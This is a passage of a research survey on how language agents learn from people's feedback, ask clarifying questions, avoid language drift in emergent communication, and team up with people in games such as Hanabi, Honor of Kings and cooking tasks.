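After each round, an unmodified copy of the same model reads the conversations and classifies people's reactions to each selection. It can recognise "not again" as a complaint without knowing which figure looks like a bat. More than 90 per cent of the reactions it labelled as positive were in fact positive or neutral. In the most successful version, the player model trains only on the selections that drew a positive reaction.

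Over six rounds, this version's completion rate rose from 31 to 82 per cent of games. When the researchers reintroduced the original model in the last round, it completed 33 per cent, so people's adaptation explains almost none of the gain. The whole experiment, which included five other versions, took 7,230 games. Pairs of people completed every game.

The model's understanding of single messages improved much less. By the end, its selection exactly matched a human listener's in only 53 per cent of turns, up from 31 per cent. Games lasted nearly seven turns on average, so most successful games probably included a selection that the speaker had to correct. The pair could still reach the goal because the speaker saw each misunderstanding and the model could act on the next message. A test that scored each message separately would not have measured this ability to recover from mistakes.

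The two studies found different effects of negative feedback. In CerealBar, an agent that learned only from positive feedback reached 76.8 per cent accuracy in the fourth round, compared with 81.0 per cent for one that learned from both positive and negative feedback. In the tangram game, versions that also learned from negative feedback did worse than those that learned only from positive feedback. Chen and colleagues point out that rejecting one selection gives little information about which of the many others was right. CerealBar's follower has only five actions, so ruling one out is much more informative. An agent with many options should therefore learn more from a correction that identifies the right choice than from a simple rejection.

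More recent agents can also learn after deployment without any change to their networks' weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a test in which such an agent receives feedback only after a task ends. The weakest form of feedback is a single bit that records whether the final state of a database is correct, much like a customer confirming that a problem has gone away. This feedback is easy to collect but doesn't show which step went wrong.

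### When to ask, and what

An agent that can ask a question may prevent a misunderstanding instead of learning from it afterwards. The IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding) contests of 2021 and 2022 were meant to encourage the development of such agents. In a world like the video game *Minecraft*, an architect describes a structure and a builder tries to make it out of coloured blocks.

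*Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes games in which people played both roles, and 126 of their 871 utterances were clarifying questions. But the organisers judged a builder that asks questions too difficult for the first contest, so they invited entries for a "silent" one. The winner acted at random, except that it favoured colours mentioned in the conversation. It scored 0.365 for completion, while a trained agent scored 0.34.

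The scoring method partly explains this result. It used the best moment of each attempt instead of the finished structure, which favoured random behaviour, according to *IGLU 2022* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2022). But three human judges who compared videos of the two agents also preferred the random one.

For the second contest, the organisers asked people to build something for a minute and describe what they had done. Other people then tried to follow each description, or marked it as unclear and asked a question. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports that this second group marked 1,056 of 8,136 instructions, or 13 per cent, as unclear. Most of their questions were about colour, direction, the number of blocks or which blocks to change. When three annotators rechecked 100 instructions, their agreement on which were unclear was only "fair" by a standard measure.

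That disagreement suggests that clarity depends on the listener as well as the sentence. Programs in the contest had to predict whether someone else had found an instruction unclear, but a working agent needs to estimate its own uncertainty. BALI, Ghose and colleagues' cooking assistant, calculated something closer to this before interrupting anyone.

Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, give the results for the three tasks:

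| Task | Measure | Baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide when to ask | F1 | 0.732 | 0.766 |
| Choose what to ask | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.341 | 0.596 |
| Build the structure | F1 | 0.150 | 0.254 |

F1 is 1 only if a program finds every correct case and raises no false alarms. For the second task, programs ranked questions that people had written. A program scores 1 if it puts the right question first, 1/2 if it puts it second, and so on. The organisers chose ranking because several questions may suit the same instruction, which makes newly written questions hard to grade.

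Teams improved much more at choosing a question than at deciding when one was needed. But the contest scored asking and building separately, so its results couldn't show whether answers helped the builders. The best builder scored 0.254, so even a perfect answer might have made little difference.

Mohanty and colleagues also had people work live with three of the builders, in 45 sessions that each compared two of them. None of the builders completed the task. People complained that the builders responded poorly to commands, placed blocks imprecisely and didn't follow instructions. People still had to choose the better builder in each session, and the most popular one won 17 of its 30 comparisons. A preference for one agent over another therefore doesn't show that either can do the task.

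### Rewarding the whole conversation

Language models have an additional reason not to ask. Developers commonly train them on people's ratings of single replies, and a question usually looks less helpful than an answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply according to how the rest of the conversation is likely to turn out. For a reply m, the reward is

MR(m) = average of R* over simulated continuations after m

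A second language model plays the user, with a goal that the assistant can't see, and the program simulates a few turns of conversation. It then scores the whole exchange:

R* = task success − length penalty + interactivity

The length penalty covers everything the user has to read and write, and a further language model rates interactivity.

Suppose a user asks for a program but leaves out a detail. If the reward ignores interactivity and is the chance of a correct program minus a length penalty, guessing immediately might earn 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, while asking about the detail first might earn 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A task-success reward based only on the current reply would give the question zero, because a question contains no program.

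In one test conversation, the simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model wrote one that also removed common words and punctuation, which the user hadn't requested, and its final version was still wrong. The model trained on whole conversations first asked about the choices the user hadn't specified, then wrote a correct function.

The gains in simulation were small in absolute terms. The trained model's success rate was 13.0 per cent on programming problems and 16.5 per cent on mathematics, compared with 11.0 and 12.5 per cent for the same base model prompted to ask questions. The gain in interactivity scores was larger, averaging 46 per cent, but language models gave those scores and training had directly rewarded a similar score.

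The trained model also learned to ask for clarification too often, which could become tiresome for users. On a separate set of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16 per cent for the untrained model. But it answered only 72 per cent of the clear ones directly, compared with 90 per cent for the untrained model.

The evidence from people is more encouraging. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three randomly assigned assistants: the base model, the base model prompted to ask questions, or the trained model. Compared with the base model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. People who used the trained model rated the quality of their documents 8.50 out of 10 on average,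 and 57 per cent of them gave at least a 9, compared with 39 per cent of those who used the base model.

The prompted assistant is the most useful comparison because it shows that asking questions isn't enough to make an assistant a good partner. People took longest with it, and the trained model cut that time by 15.6 per cent. One participant complained that the prompted assistant kept asking the same questions. Another said the base model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". A participant using the trained model also had to repeat information they had already given it. In Clark and Brennan's terms, that person had good reason to think the information was common ground, but the assistant had failed to maintain it.

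The study has no independent measure of quality, since the writers graded their own documents. It also required at least eight turns of conversation, which would hide the advantage of any assistant that could finish in two.

### What the instructor's verdict leaves out

A success rating shows that the instructor eventually got what they asked for, but not how much work it took. An instructor who explains once and one who explains four times can both report success, so researchers need another measure to tell the two cases apart. The Playhouse team measured time, and Chen and colleagues counted turns, which fell from 8.9 to 6.7 per game.

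Success can also rise because people lower their demands. Over the 11 rounds of Suhr and Artzi's study, the share of instructions that asked for several cards fell from 6.5 to 3.7 per cent, and fewer instructions mentioned landmarks such as trees and ponds. Leaders seem to have learned what the follower could manage. The follower also did slightly more of the walking, with its steps per set of cards rising from 14.8 to 15.3 while the leader's fell from 10.0 to 8.9. Rating each instruction separately would not show either change, though both affect how the pair divides the work.

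The instructor may also misjudge the agent. In the Playhouse, a setter can see whether the duck is on the shelf, but someone who asks how many chairs are in the next room may accept a wrong number if the agent states it confidently. In Chai and colleagues' experiment, the terse robot led people to believe that it had learned names it didn't know.

The largest omission is shared work, because the setter's role in every Playhouse prompt was to request something or ask a question, not to do part of the job. Setters had little occasion to say "I've done the plates", so a solver could satisfy them without keeping track of what they had already done.

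## Experiments with agents that produce messages for people

Most of the agents described so far only had to understand people. An agent that works with people must also tell them things in a way they can understand, because it may be the only one that has seen that a door is locked or a cupboard is empty. Some researchers let agents invent signals while learning a task together. Others start with agents that already produce English and train them to produce useful messages. Both approaches can lead to messages that people can't understand if agents are rewarded only for success at the task.

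### Codes that only the training partner understands

*Emergent communication* is the study of agents that develop their own signals. A common test is a game in which a speaker sees two pictures and sends a message about one of them. The listener sees the same pictures and has to pick the one the message is about. Both players earn reward if the listener picks correctly.

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker and a listener together on cartoon scenes. The speaker sent strings of symbols from a set of 100, which had no meaning at the start. On a difficult set of similar pictures, the listener chose correctly 98 per cent of the time, while people who received the same messages did so 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

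As in Say-Select, any code the two players shared would have earned the full reward. Dynalang learned English colour words in LangRoom because the program there accepted only those words.

*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) describes an early remedy in which the speaker also learned to label pictures with their conventional names. The extra task did not reduce the pair's success at the game, and many of the speaker's symbols became readable to people.

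### A measured case of language drift

Agents that have learned English can lose it during further training, which researchers call *language drift*. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured this with two translation programs. The first turned a French sentence into English, and the second turned that English into German. The researchers trained each program on ordinary translations, then trained both together on picture captions. The first program's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence, so it was not directly rewarded for keeping its English readable.

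The researchers also had a correct English version of each caption, which they used only to measure drift. Their metric was BLEU, a score of how closely a translation's words and phrases match a reference, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Training | English message (BLEU) | Final German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second program learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
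| Both learn, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with a fluency reward | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both learn, with fluency and picture rewards | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With only the task reward, the German improved by 8 points while the English lost more than half of its score. One message ended with "table" repeated several times. One pair of programs also used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where "child" was the correct English word, and the second program still translated "punk" into the German for "child".

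Most of the improvement in German did not depend on the drift. When the first program stayed fixed and only the second learned, the German score reached 22.37. Letting the English change added about 2 points.

The remedy added two terms to the reward:

R = log p(German | message) + β₁ log p(message) + β₂ log p(picture | message)

The second term comes from a language model and is higher for fluent English. The third is higher when the message matches the picture that the caption describes, which discourages fluent sentences about the wrong thing. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much each term counts. The fluency term accounted for most of the recovery in English, and the picture term added about 1 point. Lee and colleagues found no substitutions like "punk" when they used both terms. The German also improved, so making the messages readable did not hurt performance on the task. But nobody tested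 whether people could use the messages.

### Correct English with a private meaning

Lazaridou and colleagues tested their speakers with people. They started with a network that had learned to caption pictures, and people who read its captions chose the right picture 78 per cent of the time. They then trained the network further, with reward from a listener that was learning alongside it. People's accuracy fell to 62 per cent, and one of the network's messages began "it is camping camping".

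A penalty for moving away from the original captioning network raised people's success to 69 per cent, still below its starting level. The fluency reward in the translation experiment works similarly. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) groups several such remedies as ways to keep a speaker close to a pretrained language model.

The most successful method left the captioning network unchanged. It generated 20 captions, and the reward trained a separate part of the speaker to choose among them. Each caption's score was

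p(target | caption) × p(caption | target picture)

The first factor estimates how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading the caption, and the second is how likely the captioning network is to produce that caption. Suppose a common caption fits both pictures and has factors of 0.5 and 0.3, while a rarer one fits only the target and has factors of 0.95 and 0.2. The products are 0.15 and 0.19, so the speaker is more likely to send the rarer caption. People chose correctly 86 per cent of the time with this method.

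A further experiment showed that agents can give even fluent, true messages a meaning that people don't share. The speaker chose among captions that people had written for the target. When the reward trained only the part that chose captions, people succeeded 92 per cent of the time and the trained listener 88 per cent. When it also trained the networks that both agents used to process pictures, the listener's success rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88 per cent.

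In one game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" although Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess, but the trained listener chose the correct picture. The agents had apparently given the sentence an extra meaning that people did not share, perhaps about the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture. Checking the message for grammar or accuracy would not have revealed this, so researchers need to test such agents with people.

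Another remedy is to train the speaker with a partner that doesn't adapt. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions and then froze it. When the speaker with the penalty was trained with this listener, people's success rate rose from 69 to 75 per cent.

In *Toward Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Agents that Communicate Through Text-Based Natural Language*, Eloff and Engelbrecht (2021) similarly began by training a guide with a program that interpreted commands such as "Move up three blocks". The guide used a vocabulary of 31 English words to direct a second agent that couldn't see the maze. The two completed every maze, although the guide's English was imperfect. The program had matched each command to the most similar one it knew, so the guide could earn reward for commands that were only nearly correct. The experiment used only six mazes and no human partners.

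### Tying messages to observations and descriptions

A message can also have a training objective of its own. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, trained each agent to compress what it saw into a message and then reconstruct what it saw from that message. They added this loss to the agent's training:

L = ‖φ − φ̂‖²

Here φ is the agent's numerical summary of the image, and φ̂ is its reconstruction of that summary from the message. A message that leaves out an open door therefore produces a larger error.

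In one task, two agents earned a reward of 1 if they opened a red door before a blue one. Their average reward was 0.984 when their messages were trained for reconstruction, 0.174 when the messages were trained on task reward alone, and 0.123 without messages. Adding task reward to the reconstruction training made the agents do worse on two of the three tasks and no better on the third.

These messages are grounded because they depend on what the agent perceives. But two agents may use different symbols for the same thing, so a person might need a separate dictionary for each agent.

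In 2024, Huao Li and colleagues introduced LangGround, which uses language descriptions to give agents a common reference. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested a method based on it in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A pretrained encoder turns a description of what the agent sees into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training reduces the distance between this embedding and the agent's message. The message should therefore resemble the embedding of a sentence that a person could understand, but it is still a list of numbers, so a person would need a program to find the sentence with the nearest embedding.

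### Training agents to describe what they see

Toquebiau and colleagues built LAMARL, a system in which agents send each other messages in words. In one task, four agents search a grid for two prey and have to coordinate to catch them. Each agent sees only a 5 × 5 area. During training, a set of rules turns each observation into a description such as "Prey North". The agents learn to produce these descriptions, and each receives all the agents' messages before choosing an action.

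Training combines four losses:

L = β₁L_policy + β₂L_value + β₃L_caption + β₄L_match

The policy and value losses are the usual reinforcement learning losses for choosing actions and predicting returns. The caption loss penalises the agent for giving a low probability to the words of the correct description. If the agent gives "Prey" a probability of 0.9 and "North" 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.5, or about 0.80.

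The matching loss trains the agent to interpret messages. One network encodes scenes and another encodes descriptions. Training makes their outputs similar when a scene and a description match, and different when they don't. Each weight β is 1 divided by the value of its loss in the previous round of training, which keeps any one loss from dominating.

The language has only 6 to 11 words per task, and messages average 1.19 words. An agent can report where it sees something and, in some tasks, what colour the thing is, but it can't ask a question, make a request or announce what it will do next.

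LAMARL achieved the best final performance on all five tasks, ahead of agents that used codes learned from reward, codes trained for reconstruction, the method based on LangGround, or no communication. The researchers designed the descriptions to include only facts relevant to the task, while agents that learned a code from reward had to learn what to communicate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using words instead of codes. However, the method based on LangGround also learned from descriptions, and it did worse than LAMARL.

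In the predator-prey task, agents that had learned to describe scenes in language did better than agents that had not, even when neither could send messages. The language losses also train the network that processes observations, so they can improve the information the agent uses to choose an action.

To test LAMARL with new partners, Toquebiau and colleagues mixed agents from up to four separate training runs and ran 25,000 games with each type of team. LAMARL had the highest success rate for every type, and its rate fell only moderately as the teams became more mixed. The rate fell more for agents with learned codes, including those trained with the method based on LangGround. But every LAMARL agent had learned from the same rules, so its "new" partners already used the same words in the same way, whereas a person might call the same place "top left" or "by the wall".

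The paper also describes a test of "human-agent interaction", but no people took part. The researchers placed trained agents in an empty grid and inserted messages that reported prey to the north, south, east or west. For each action, they calculated

change = p(action with message) / p(action without message) − 1

If a message raises the probability of moving north from 0.2 to 0.3, the relative change is 0.5. The agents generally became more likely to move in the reported direction. The effect was less clear for "west", because these agents already tended to move left.

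This is a useful check that words influence the agents' actions, and many of the robots in earlier sections failed it. It doesn't show that a person would understand the agents' messages, know which words to send the agents, or catch more prey with their help.

### People who learn an agent's tokens

People can also try to learn the agents' code. *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a game in which a parent searches a 9 × 9 grid for a lost child. The child sends a single token to indicate its location, and the parent has 20 steps to get there. The researchers recruited 106 people online and excluded 30 who left early or failed an attention check. Each participant played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child, with an agent in the other role. Participants had to work out for themselves what the tokens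 meant.

One group used *prototype* tokens, which are points in a space that the agents learned during training. Each of the nine tokens refers to a patch of the grid, and tokens that are close together tend to refer to nearby patches. The other group used *one-hot* tokens, which are all equally far apart. Both groups saw numbered tokens arranged on a map, but the researchers shuffled the one-hot tokens. Someone who had learned what one prototype meant could therefore guess what its neighbours meant, while someone with one-hot tokens had to learn each one separately.

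| Measure | Prototype tokens | One-hot tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps per round, both roles | 12.74 | 13.64 |
| Average steps when the person was the child | 13.09 | 14.54 |
| Correlation of reaction time with round number, person as child | −0.24 | −0.08 |

The negative correlations mean that people chose tokens faster as they played more rounds. The trend was stronger with prototypes, which Karten and colleagues interpret as faster learning. However, a correlation measures how consistent the trend was, not how many seconds people saved. The researchers also found no direct evidence that teams got better at the game over time, so the reaction times are only indirect evidence that people were learning the code.

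Prototypes significantly improved team performance only when the person was the child and sent the token. They made no significant difference when the agent sent the token and the person had to interpret it. The researchers suggest that people kept exploring after an unhelpful message, while the agent did not. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that people can learn to address an agent in its code than that the code helps them understand the agent.

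A second experiment tested how often agents should send messages. The analysis included 126 people after exclusions. Each person steered a car through a junction without seeing the other cars, which agents controlled. People got through safely in 74.6 per cent of rounds when the agents sent messages at every step, 80.1 per cent when they sent about half as many, and 79.1 per cent when they sent about 30 per cent as many. The interface translated the messages into warning triangles, so the experiment tested the amount of information, not whether people could learn the code. The statistical test treated 2,408 rounds as independent although each person played about 20, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

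### What language models tell their teammates

Agents built on language models can write to each other in English from the start. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., June 2026) introduced ALEM, a survival game that tests whether such agents can work together. Three agents gather resources, make tools and fight enemies. Some tasks require two or three of them to act on the same target at once, or one to finish what another has started. The main tests used three copies of the same model, and no person played alongside an agent.

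In the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5 per cent of the available coordination reward with messages and 5.3 per cent without them. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, earned 8.8 per cent with messages and 3.8 per cent without them. Removing messages had much less effect on rewards for tasks that an agent could do alone.

Tessera and colleagues then had another language model classify what 2,375 messages did.

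| Content of message | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Gemma 4 31B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes or refers to a joint target | 39.1 | 30.6 |
| Asks a teammate to take an action or role | 41.1 | 31.1 |
| Coordinates timing | 35.7 | 21.7 |

The more successful model did all three more often, and the largest gap was in timing. In the hardest setting alone, only the timing gap was clearly greater than zero. Referring to timing plausibly helps in tasks that require simultaneous action, but the two models also differ in how well they plan and reason. A causal test would delete references to timing from one model's messages, leave the rest unchanged and measure the effect on coordination.

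Fewer than 2 per cent of either model's messages in the hardest setting contained a question. The agents mostly announced what they were doing, asked for help or told each other what to do. This may work among copies of one model, which are likely to interpret an instruction in the same way, but a person who received "Do together when everyone is ready" might need to ask where to stand.

Although they also shared English, all six teams that mixed different models earned less coordination reward than the same models averaged in single-model teams. The mean gap was 3.3 percentage points. Mismatched habits of communication could explain this, but the weakest member could also lower the whole team's reward, because a task that needs all three agents fails if one arrives late, however clearly the others have explained the plan.

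## Studies of people and agents as teammates

The teams in Tessera and colleagues' survival game shared English, but none included a person. Other researchers have put people and agents on the same team and measured results such as the team's score, its win rate or how much of the work the person had to do. These studies provide the most direct evidence on whether language makes an agent a better partner. Language helped a great deal in some of them, but in one, the teams that could not exchange messages scored highest.

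### An instruction that shapes training

Two agents that learn Say-Select together settle on an arbitrary code, because many codes earn the full reward. Hu and Sadigh developed a method called instructRL that uses a sentence to steer them towards the code a person would expect. Before training, someone writes an instruction for Bob, the player who picks up the balls: "I should select the same number as my partner." At each step, a language model receives this instruction and Alice's latest number, and gives a probability to each thing Bob could do next. Apart from some random exploration, Bob takes the action a with the highest value of

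Q(a) + λ log p(a)

where Q(a) is the usual estimate of the return from that action, p(a) is the language model's probability, and λ sets how much the instruction counts.

Hu and Sadigh set λ to 0.25. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to picking up ball 3 and 0.1 to picking up ball 5. The second term is then −0.03 for ball 3 and −0.58 for ball 5, which gives ball 3 an advantage of 0.55. If the two actions have equal Q values, Bob picks up ball 3. If picking up ball 5 has a Q value 1.0 higher, he does that despite the instruction.

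The limit on the instruction's influence helps at the end of the game. The instruction doesn't mention quitting, and the language model couldn't work out when Bob should quit. But picking up a ball worth −1 instead of quitting loses a point, which outweighs an advantage of 0.55, so Bob can learn from reward when to quit. In all ten training runs, Bob and Alice reached the policy that Hu and Sadigh considered intuitive. Alice learned by ordinary Q-learning with no instruction.

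### Ten people play Hanabi

Hu and Sadigh then tested the method with people, using the card game Hanabi. Two players try to lay down cards in five colours, playing each colour in order from 1 to 5. They can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited supply of hints to tell their partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. The score is the number of cards played correctly, up to 25, but a third wrong card ends the game with a score of zero.

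A hint can mean "play this card" or "keep this card, because we'll need it later". Experienced players often agree that colour hints mean "play" and number hints mean "keep". The reverse works equally well, so their agreement is a convention, like the codes in Say-Select.

The researchers wrote one instruction for each convention. For every combination of a partner's last move and a possible reply, they asked GPT-3.5 whether an agent following the instruction should make that reply. They stored the yes-or-no answers and used them to guide training, gradually reducing λ. The resulting agents followed their conventions. When paired with copies of themselves, they played about as well as an agent trained by plain Q-learning, with average scores of 23.8 and 23.9 compared with its 24.0.

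Ten people each played three games in random order: one with the plain Q-learning agent, one with an instructRL agent whose instruction they had not seen, and one with an instructRL agent after reading the instruction it was trained on.

| Agent | Mean score | Games lost | Mean score in games not lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 9.8 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| instructRL, person had not seen the instruction | 7.8 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
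| instructRL, person had seen the instruction | 18.7 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because a lost game scores zero. It shows that reading the instruction helped mainly by preventing losses. When people avoided three wrong cards, they scored nearly as well without it. Each row covers only ten games, so the averages are imprecise (standard errors of 2.2 to 3.4 points), but the gain from reading the instruction is still large.

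People who had not seen the instruction did no better with instructRL than with plain Q-learning, so training with language did not by itself make the agent a better partner. The instruction helped by telling people how the agent would act, and a written explanation of the agent's convention would have worked just as well. It gave the pair some common ground, as the term is used for conversation, before the game began. Neither partner could add to that in words during play, and the agent had no input through which a person could tell it anything.

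The study also doesn't show how much the special training mattered. Hu and Sadigh argue that people coordinate better with a policy that someone can summarise in a sentence, and instructRL produces such policies. The plain agent used a mixture of colour and number hints, which is harder to summarise but still possible. If a fourth group had read a description of that agent's habits and also scored 18, that would have shown that the benefit came entirely from the explanation.

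A person at home would usually give instructions to an agent that had already finished training. Hu and Sadigh approximated this without human players. They took the plain Q-learning agent, added λ log p to its fixed Q values, and paired it with an agent trained on the same instruction. The pair's average score rose from 21.13 to 21.30 with one instruction and from 21.86 to 22.04 with the other. These gains appeared only within a narrow range of λ, and the adapted agent played worse with copies of itself as λ increased. The method therefore needs new training for each instruction, which would be impractical for a partner who changes their mind.

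### Commands in Honor of Kings

In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) let people give instructions during play. They used *Honor of Kings*, a mobile game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Agents already play it better than most experts, but their plans are hard for human teammates to follow. Players normally share plans by dragging a signal button to a place on a small map. Gao and colleagues converted these signals and the agents' own plans into a common format with three parts: one of 144 locations, something to do there, and a time limit of 20 seconds.

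They trained three networks in turn. One learned from human games to predict which commands people would send, so that the agent could propose plans in the same format. Another learned to carry out commands. It earned the game's ordinary rewards, plus an extra reward for each step that brought it closer to the commanded location:

extra reward = previous distance − new distance

The remaining network, the selector, chose which of the current commands to carry out, based on the rewards each was likely to bring. The agent therefore trained directly on following commands and separately on when to follow them.

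Thirty experienced players took part, half from the top 1 per cent and half from the top 30 per cent. They played alongside three types of agent without knowing which type they had. The opposing team always consisted of agents that did not communicate.

| Team | Agents that don't communicate (% won) | Agents that follow commands at random (% won) | Agents with the selector (% won) |
|---|---|---|---|
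| One top-30% player, four agents | 23 | 5 | 37 |
| One top-1% player, four agents | 42 | 28 | 54 |
| Two top-1% players, three agents | 26 | 18 | 39 |
| Three top-1% players, two agents | 8 | 3 | 18 |

Communication raised the win rate by 10 to 14 percentage points in every type of team. The agents could not send messages to each other in these games, so the gain came from communication with people. It also depended on the agents choosing well which commands to follow. Agents that followed commands at random lost more often than agents that received none, which suggests that obeying indiscriminately can be worse than ignoring commands altogether. The agents with the selector followed 73 per cent of commands from the stronger players and 61 per cent of those from other players.

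The agents also sent commands to people. The strongest players followed 79 per cent of the commands from the selector agents and 36 per cent of those from the random agents. Some of the gain may therefore have come from people following the agents' commands. The study cannot separate this effect from that of agents following people's messages, because it has no condition with messages in only one direction.

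This is strong evidence for communication but weaker evidence for grounding language, because the signals are buttons whose meanings the game's designers fixed in advance and every participant already knew. The agents also used only the location in each command they accepted. They went there but then followed their own policy, so someone who signalled a teammate to defend a tower might have seen it attack a nearby enemy instead. The location may be enough for many commands, but a robot told to "fetch the red cup" has to do more than go to the right shelf.

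### Understanding a command in time

In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) let people use their own words with an agent in a test based on *Overcooked*, a video game in which players share a kitchen and prepare orders before they expire. People could pause the game to type a message, or speak while playing. They tended to say things like "chop 3 tomatoes", followed by "one more", which a partner can understand only by remembering the first request.

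A large language model can interpret such requests, but it may take several seconds, while players act about three times a second. The researchers therefore divided the work between a large model and faster components. The large model, GPT-3.5, interprets the person's request, writes replies and checks whether the request has been fulfilled. A smaller, faster model chooses the next task, such as chopping lettuce, and a hand-written program moves the character. No part of the agent was trained by reinforcement learning in the game, although the researchers suggest that a trained policy could replace the hand-written program.

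Sixty volunteers, 15 on each of four kitchen maps, played with this agent and with versions that had only one of the two language models. The researchers measured delays and tested ambiguous requests without the volunteers.

| Measure | Large model only | Small model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between a request and the choice of a task (seconds) | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Ambiguous requests fulfilled (%) | 70 | 30 | 70 |
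| Score, ring-shaped kitchen | 80.9 | 92.5 | 114.4 |
| Score, kitchen divided in two | 33.0 | 57.7 | 100.3 |
| Score, kitchen with a bottleneck | 102.4 | 103.8 | 130.3 |
| Score, kitchen with faster play | 60.8 | 71.2 | 117.2 |

The version with only the large model fulfilled as many ambiguous requests as the full agent, yet people scored lowest with it on every map. It often acted too late, and its soups burned. The version with only the small model was quicker, but in one test, after the researchers asked it for a particular soup, it kept making that soup when nobody needed any more.

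The slow version also planned its own cooking slowly when nobody was speaking, so the delay affected more than language. The volunteers also never played with an agent that couldn't communicate. The study therefore shows that one talking agent was a better partner than two other talking agents, but it cannot show that talking helped.

### The same kitchen with and without messages

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a similar burger kitchen and randomly assigned people to one of four groups, in which both partners could send messages, only the agent could, only the person could, or neither could. The agent, built on the language model GPT-4o mini, wrote messages of fewer than ten words. People clicked buttons to send ready-made messages, such as a request for bread.

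Each person also played with two versions of the agent, one with a module that periodically summarised the person's habits and plans so that the agent could adapt to them, and one without it. The researchers excluded incomplete or passive sessions, which left 68 people, and compared each person's best score from three games with each version.

| Who could send messages | People | Mean best score, agent without the module | Mean best score, agent with the module |
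|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Person only | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The silent teams scored highest and the teams with two-way messages scored lowest. They differed by 13 to 16 points, about what a team earns for one lettuce burger (15). Scores varied widely within each group, but the overall effect of communication was statistically significant.

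The participants' accounts suggest why. They found it hard to attend to the agent's messages while cooking, and they judged its intentions mostly from its movements. Sending a message meant reaching for the mouse, and most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game. Those who did read the agent's messages said this helped them avoid jobs that the agent was already doing. Spoken messages might have helped in the same way without taking anyone's eyes or hands off the game.

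Messages also had little to add in this task because both partners could see the whole kitchen, including what the other was carrying and how long the beef had been cooking. The researchers had tried to make messages useful by giving the burgers overlapping ingredients, so that a single action did not reveal which order a player was working on, but a few more seconds of watching probably did. The result is good evidence that messages can hinder more than they help in a fast game where everything is visible, but it would be a mistake to extend it to a partner in another room.

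The module that tracked people's habits raised the average score from 115.5 to 136 when a simple program played the human's part. With people, it made no significant difference to the score, but they felt that the agent with the module understood them better. This result, like the false confidence in Chai and colleagues' terse robot, is a reason not to treat a feeling of being understood as a measure of teamwork.

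*Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a team without people. Language-model agents searched a building for 35 victims and rescued everyone in an average of 731 steps with messages and 718 without them. Removing their memory had a much larger effect, raising the average to 1,062 steps, because the agents searched the same places again.

Words may matter more when the difficulty is knowing what the other player will choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played this game repeatedly with a chatbot. When they could communicate, people cooperated with the chatbot at least as much as with another person. As in Hanabi, communication changed what people did more than what the machine did, since the chatbot behaved in much the same way whether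 or not they could talk. The researchers conclude that talking helped people settle on cooperation.

### What talking costs a person

A team's score doesn't measure the effort people spend communicating with an agent. *What Can I Do for You* (2026) compares four ways of playing a virtual reality game: alone, directing an AI companion, discussing what to do with it, or letting it play. All three kinds of help reduced the workload that players reported, and letting the companion play reduced it most. Discussion was less mentally demanding than giving directions, but the two did not differ significantly in overall workload. The researchers suggest that coordinating with a companion can add back some of the mental effort that its help saves.

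The arrangement with the lowest workload was not the one people enjoyed most. Several participants found it less engaging to let the companion play, and one described it as "not really a game". Someone may be happy to let a robot wash the dishes without talking to it, but a person who likes cooking may want a partner to talk to.

Players might find it easier to give instructions in ordinary language than to choose commands from a menu. *F.A.C.U.L* (2025) describes a shooting-game companion that follows such instructions. Twenty-four regular players compared it with commands on a selection wheel, with human teammates and with playing alone. They preferred it for carrying out commands accurately and collaborating efficiently. But the researchers had chosen people who already used the companion, and asked for their preferences instead of measuring how often each arrangement won.

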